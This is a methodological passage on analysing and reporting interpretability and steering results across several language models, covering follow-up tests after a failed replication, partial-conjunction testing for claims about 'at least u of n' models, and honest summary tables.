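Several causes can produce the same failure, and each calls for a different follow-up.

| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few fitting pairs | Refit on many more balanced pairs and test every fit on the same new questions | The fits converge on a clear effect |
| A badly chosen layer | Repeat the layer search with new screening examples | Another layer passes on unused partitions |
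| A floor or ceiling | Use the same score for an intervention known to work | That intervention barely changes the score either |
| Coarse rounding | Repeat the test with 32-bit numbers | The signs become consistent |
| A real difference between models | Run these checks in both models and compare their effects directly | A clear difference remains |

A ceiling effect can force a null result. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edit a step in a model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. They compare the success rate on tasks the model originally answered correctly with the rate on all tasks. If the model originally answered every task correctly, the two groups are identical and the gap must be zero, however the model uses its reasoning. None of the four model deployments in their main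 comparison had perfect accuracy.

A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain Llama's routing result, because deleting content lowers the answer margin substantially, so the margin has room to fall.

The choice of layer or task may better explain the failure. Wei and colleagues also asked for the answer as an adjective ("African") or as an invented code defined in the prompt. Llama's routing effect was positive in the screening group and both partitions at three layers for continent names, eight for adjectives and fifteen for codes. But only two of the fifteen layers for codes meet the stricter 80 per cent rule, so the effect appears often but doesn't reliably exceed that of random changes on individual questions. Running the refitting test on code answers would show whether the failure is specific to continent names.

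Rounding may also matter, because the models ran with coarse 16-bit numbers. Wei and colleagues publish raw losses for two layers in Qwen and two in Gemma, averaged over twelve questions. Multiplied by twelve, each loss is a multiple of 0.125, up to rounding, which suggests that a single question's margin changes in steps of that size. If Llama's scores have the same spacing, its effect of 0.102 is smaller than one step, and with six questions per partition, a few rounding errors could change the sign of an effect.

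Models that passed need the same follow-up tests as the model that failed. Otherwise the failing model gets extra chances to pass while the other results go unchecked. Wei and colleagues later remeasured the routing effect in Qwen, which had passed, using 32-bit numbers at the same earlier layers and on the same 24 country pairs. This time the interval included zero. The question wording and country orders also differed, so the change may not be due to precision. The paper reports this result only in an appendix, although it qualifies one of the two passes.

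A follow-up chosen after the failure is exploratory, and researchers should label it that way in the report. They should also list every follow-up they tried, since each is another chance to pass by luck. Wei and colleagues label their timing analysis a diagnostic reanalysis of existing data, so readers know how much weight to give it. A successful follow-up should not replace the original verdict until it has passed a new test on new data.

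### Why pooling can hide a failure

Suppose the p-values for three models are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.30. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, gives 0.00013. This is lower than any of the three p-values, even though the third model shows no clear effect. The null hypothesis for the combined test is that none of the models has the effect. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) points out that an ordinary meta-analysis will typically reject this kind of hypothesis if just one study is highly significant.

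An average can also hide a failure in one model. The earlier routing effects on the new countries average 1.30 over the three models, but Gemma accounts for 84 per cent of the total. The average would be positive even if Llama's effect were −3. Wei and colleagues rightly refuse to pool these values, because a unit of answer margin may not mean the same thing in different models.

A pooled result is useful as long as the separate results appear beside it. Pan and Pan found a positive gap in all four deployments, including one of 7.4 percentage points in GLM-5.3, their main model. They also report a pooled odds ratio of 1.70 for the link between answering correctly and responding properly to the edit. Without the separate results, readers couldn't rule out that the link had an odds ratio of about 2 in three deployments and was absent in the fourth.

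### Testing "at least two of three"

Researchers who want to claim an effect in several models need to test whether it appears in at least some chosen number of them, between one and all. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes the partial conjunction test, which does this, for counting the datasets on which one algorithm beats another. The same test can count the models in which an effect appears.

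Suppose a researcher wants to claim that an effect is present in at least u of n models. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) defines the null hypothesis as at least n − u + 1 of the n effects being absent. For a claim of "at least two of three", the null hypothesis is that at least two models lack the effect. Each model's p-value must be valid, meaning that if the effect is absent, the probability of a p-value of t or less is at most t.

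Benjamini and Heller published a general test in 2008. Wang and Owen describe it as ignoring the u − 1 smallest p-values and applying a meta-analysis to the rest. If the meta-analysis is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of values left, the result is

p-value for "at least u of n" = (n − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value).

For the three models above, this gives:

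| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 3 × 0.001 | 0.003 |
| At least two of three | 2 × 0.004 | 0.008 |
| All three | 1 × 0.30 | 0.30 |

The data support an effect in at least two models but not in all three. The factor for two models is 2 because, if only one model has the effect, the second-smallest p-value can be 0.004 or less only if at least one of the other two models gives such a value by chance. The probability of that is at most 2 × 0.004 = 0.008. This bound holds even when the p-values are not independent, which is useful because researchers often test all the models on the same questions.

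A researcher can test whether at least one model has the effect, then at least two, then at least three, and stop at the first failure. The number in the last test that passes is a lower bound on how many models have the effect, which here is two. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) explains this procedure for studies in general. The Bonferroni version uses the same calculation as Holm's correction for multiple tests, so the researcher can also name the two models.

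"All n" is the strictest claim, and its p-value is the largest of the n p-values. *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension* (2012) shows how this can waste evidence when one study searches more widely than the other. In its example, geneticists test a million variants and follow up 200 of them. One variant has a p-value of 0.025/1,000,000 in the first study and 0.025/200 in the second. The larger value, 0.000125, looks weak among a million tests, although the follow-up tested only 200 variants.

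The same problem arises if researchers search hundreds of attention heads in one model and test five of them in another. They can correct each p-value for the search in its own model. In the genetic example, both corrected values are 0.025, which limits the chance of any false finding to 5 per cent.

A label-scrambling test on three fitting pairs never gives a p-value below 0.1, so it could not support a claim about even one model at the 5 per cent level, with or without such a correction.

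A result of two out of three is also weak evidence about language models in general. If the three were a random sample of all models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with the effect would run from 9 to 99 per cent. They aren't a random sample, because researchers usually pick popular, freely available models that fit on their hardware. Developers also train many of these models on similar text, so a second version of Llama adds less evidence than an unrelated model would.

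### Steering that works in two families

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports failures prominently. Radwan looks for a direction that represents valence, meaning how positive or negative a text is. Radwan averages a model's activations over about 50 short texts for each of nine emotion categories, including a neutral one, and takes the direction along which the nine averages vary most. Radwan then steers the model by adding this direction at five strengths, and calculates the rank correlation between the strength and how positive the output is.

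| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | 0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 0 |
| Gemma-4-e2b | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 0 |

Radwan states in the abstract that steering works only in the Llama and Mistral families, so people who read no further still learn that it doesn't work everywhere. Radwan repeats this in the results and in a section on the method's limits, and lists every model in an appendix.

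The null results also seem reasonably precise. Radwan gives no intervals, but the p-value for the base Mistral model corresponds to roughly 260 independent outputs. With that many, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.12, well below the correlation of 0.32 in the weakest successful model.

The explanation for the failures is less certain. Radwan attributes them to differences in pretraining between model families, not to instruction training, because base and instruction-trained versions steer about equally well. But those comparisons cover only Llama and Mistral, where steering works in both versions. Model size is another possible cause, since two of the failing models have under 2 billion parameters and every successful one has at least 7 billion. Qwen3-8B may fail because its direction is most readable near the last layer, and steering that late would leave few layers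 to act on the change.

Radwan also removed the direction and found that a separate classifier's accuracy at reading sentiment from the activations fell by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 5.5 in Llama. Steering therefore had no clear effect in Qwen3-8B even though the direction carried much of the sentiment information the classifier used. A report can accurately say that adding this direction at these strengths didn't work in the Qwen and Gemma models tested, but "cannot be steered" would also cover directions, layers and strengths that Radwan didn't try.

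### One label for six different results

Some researchers register a middle category between success and failure. In *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) tested three models that turn measurements of cells' gene activity into vectors. They asked whether these vectors beat a simple baseline at predicting how strongly cells respond to a genetic change.

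To reach their top category, a model needed an average gain of at least 0.020 in R² (the share of variation explained), a gain that large in at least four of five seeds, and a clear gain over random features. The seeds varied the training of the small network that made the predictions. A model that missed the top category could still count as a "partial replication" if it passed two checks on the controls and beat either the baseline or the random features on average.

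| Model | Gain over baseline, first dataset | Seeds | Gain over baseline, second dataset | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | +0.005 | 1 of 5 | +0.029 | 3 of 5 |
| scGPT | −0.019 | 1 of 5 | −0.022 | 0 of 5 |
| UCE | −0.005 | 1 of 5 | −0.079 | 0 of 5 |

All six results received the label "partial replication", which covered both a near miss and a result in the wrong direction. In the second dataset, Geneformer beat the baseline by 0.029 (interval 0.017 to 0.044) and missed the top category by one seed. UCE did clearly worse than the baseline in that dataset but received the same label because it beat random features.

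Shoeibi and Yousefi handle this well in other respects. They kept the registered verdict for Geneformer despite the favourable interval, reported the signed differences, and explained that "partial" doesn't mean better than the baseline. But they saved individual predictions only for Geneformer, so they can't calculate comparable intervals for the other two models. Researchers should save every example's result for every model, because they won't know in advance which failure they will need to explain.

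### A results table and two sentences

A table with one row per model prevents most of these problems. Here is one for the earlier routing effect of Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Full fit's effect on new countries (95% interval) | Fits that pass | Verdict on refitting | Other relevant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.515 (0.403 to 0.577) | 3 of 4 | Passed | Interval includes zero in a 32-bit run with different wording |
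| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 3.280 (2.853 to 3.681) | 4 of 4 | Passed | Only one earlier layer tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.102 (0.075 to 0.120) | 2 of 4 | Not established (unstable or too imprecise) | More layers with a positive effect for code answers, but no refitting test on them |

A complete version would add the effect measured in each fit, with its interval, and the smallest effect that would matter. It would also mark which results came from the original plan and which were exploratory.

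This summary overclaims:

> In Qwen, Gemma and Llama, answers depend robustly on routing at earlier layers and then on content.

This one is accurate:

> On new countries, deleting the full-fit routing direction at the earlier layers did more damage than random changes in all three models. The effect met the refitting criterion only in Qwen and Gemma. Two of the four fits failed in Llama, so the effect's robustness there is not established.
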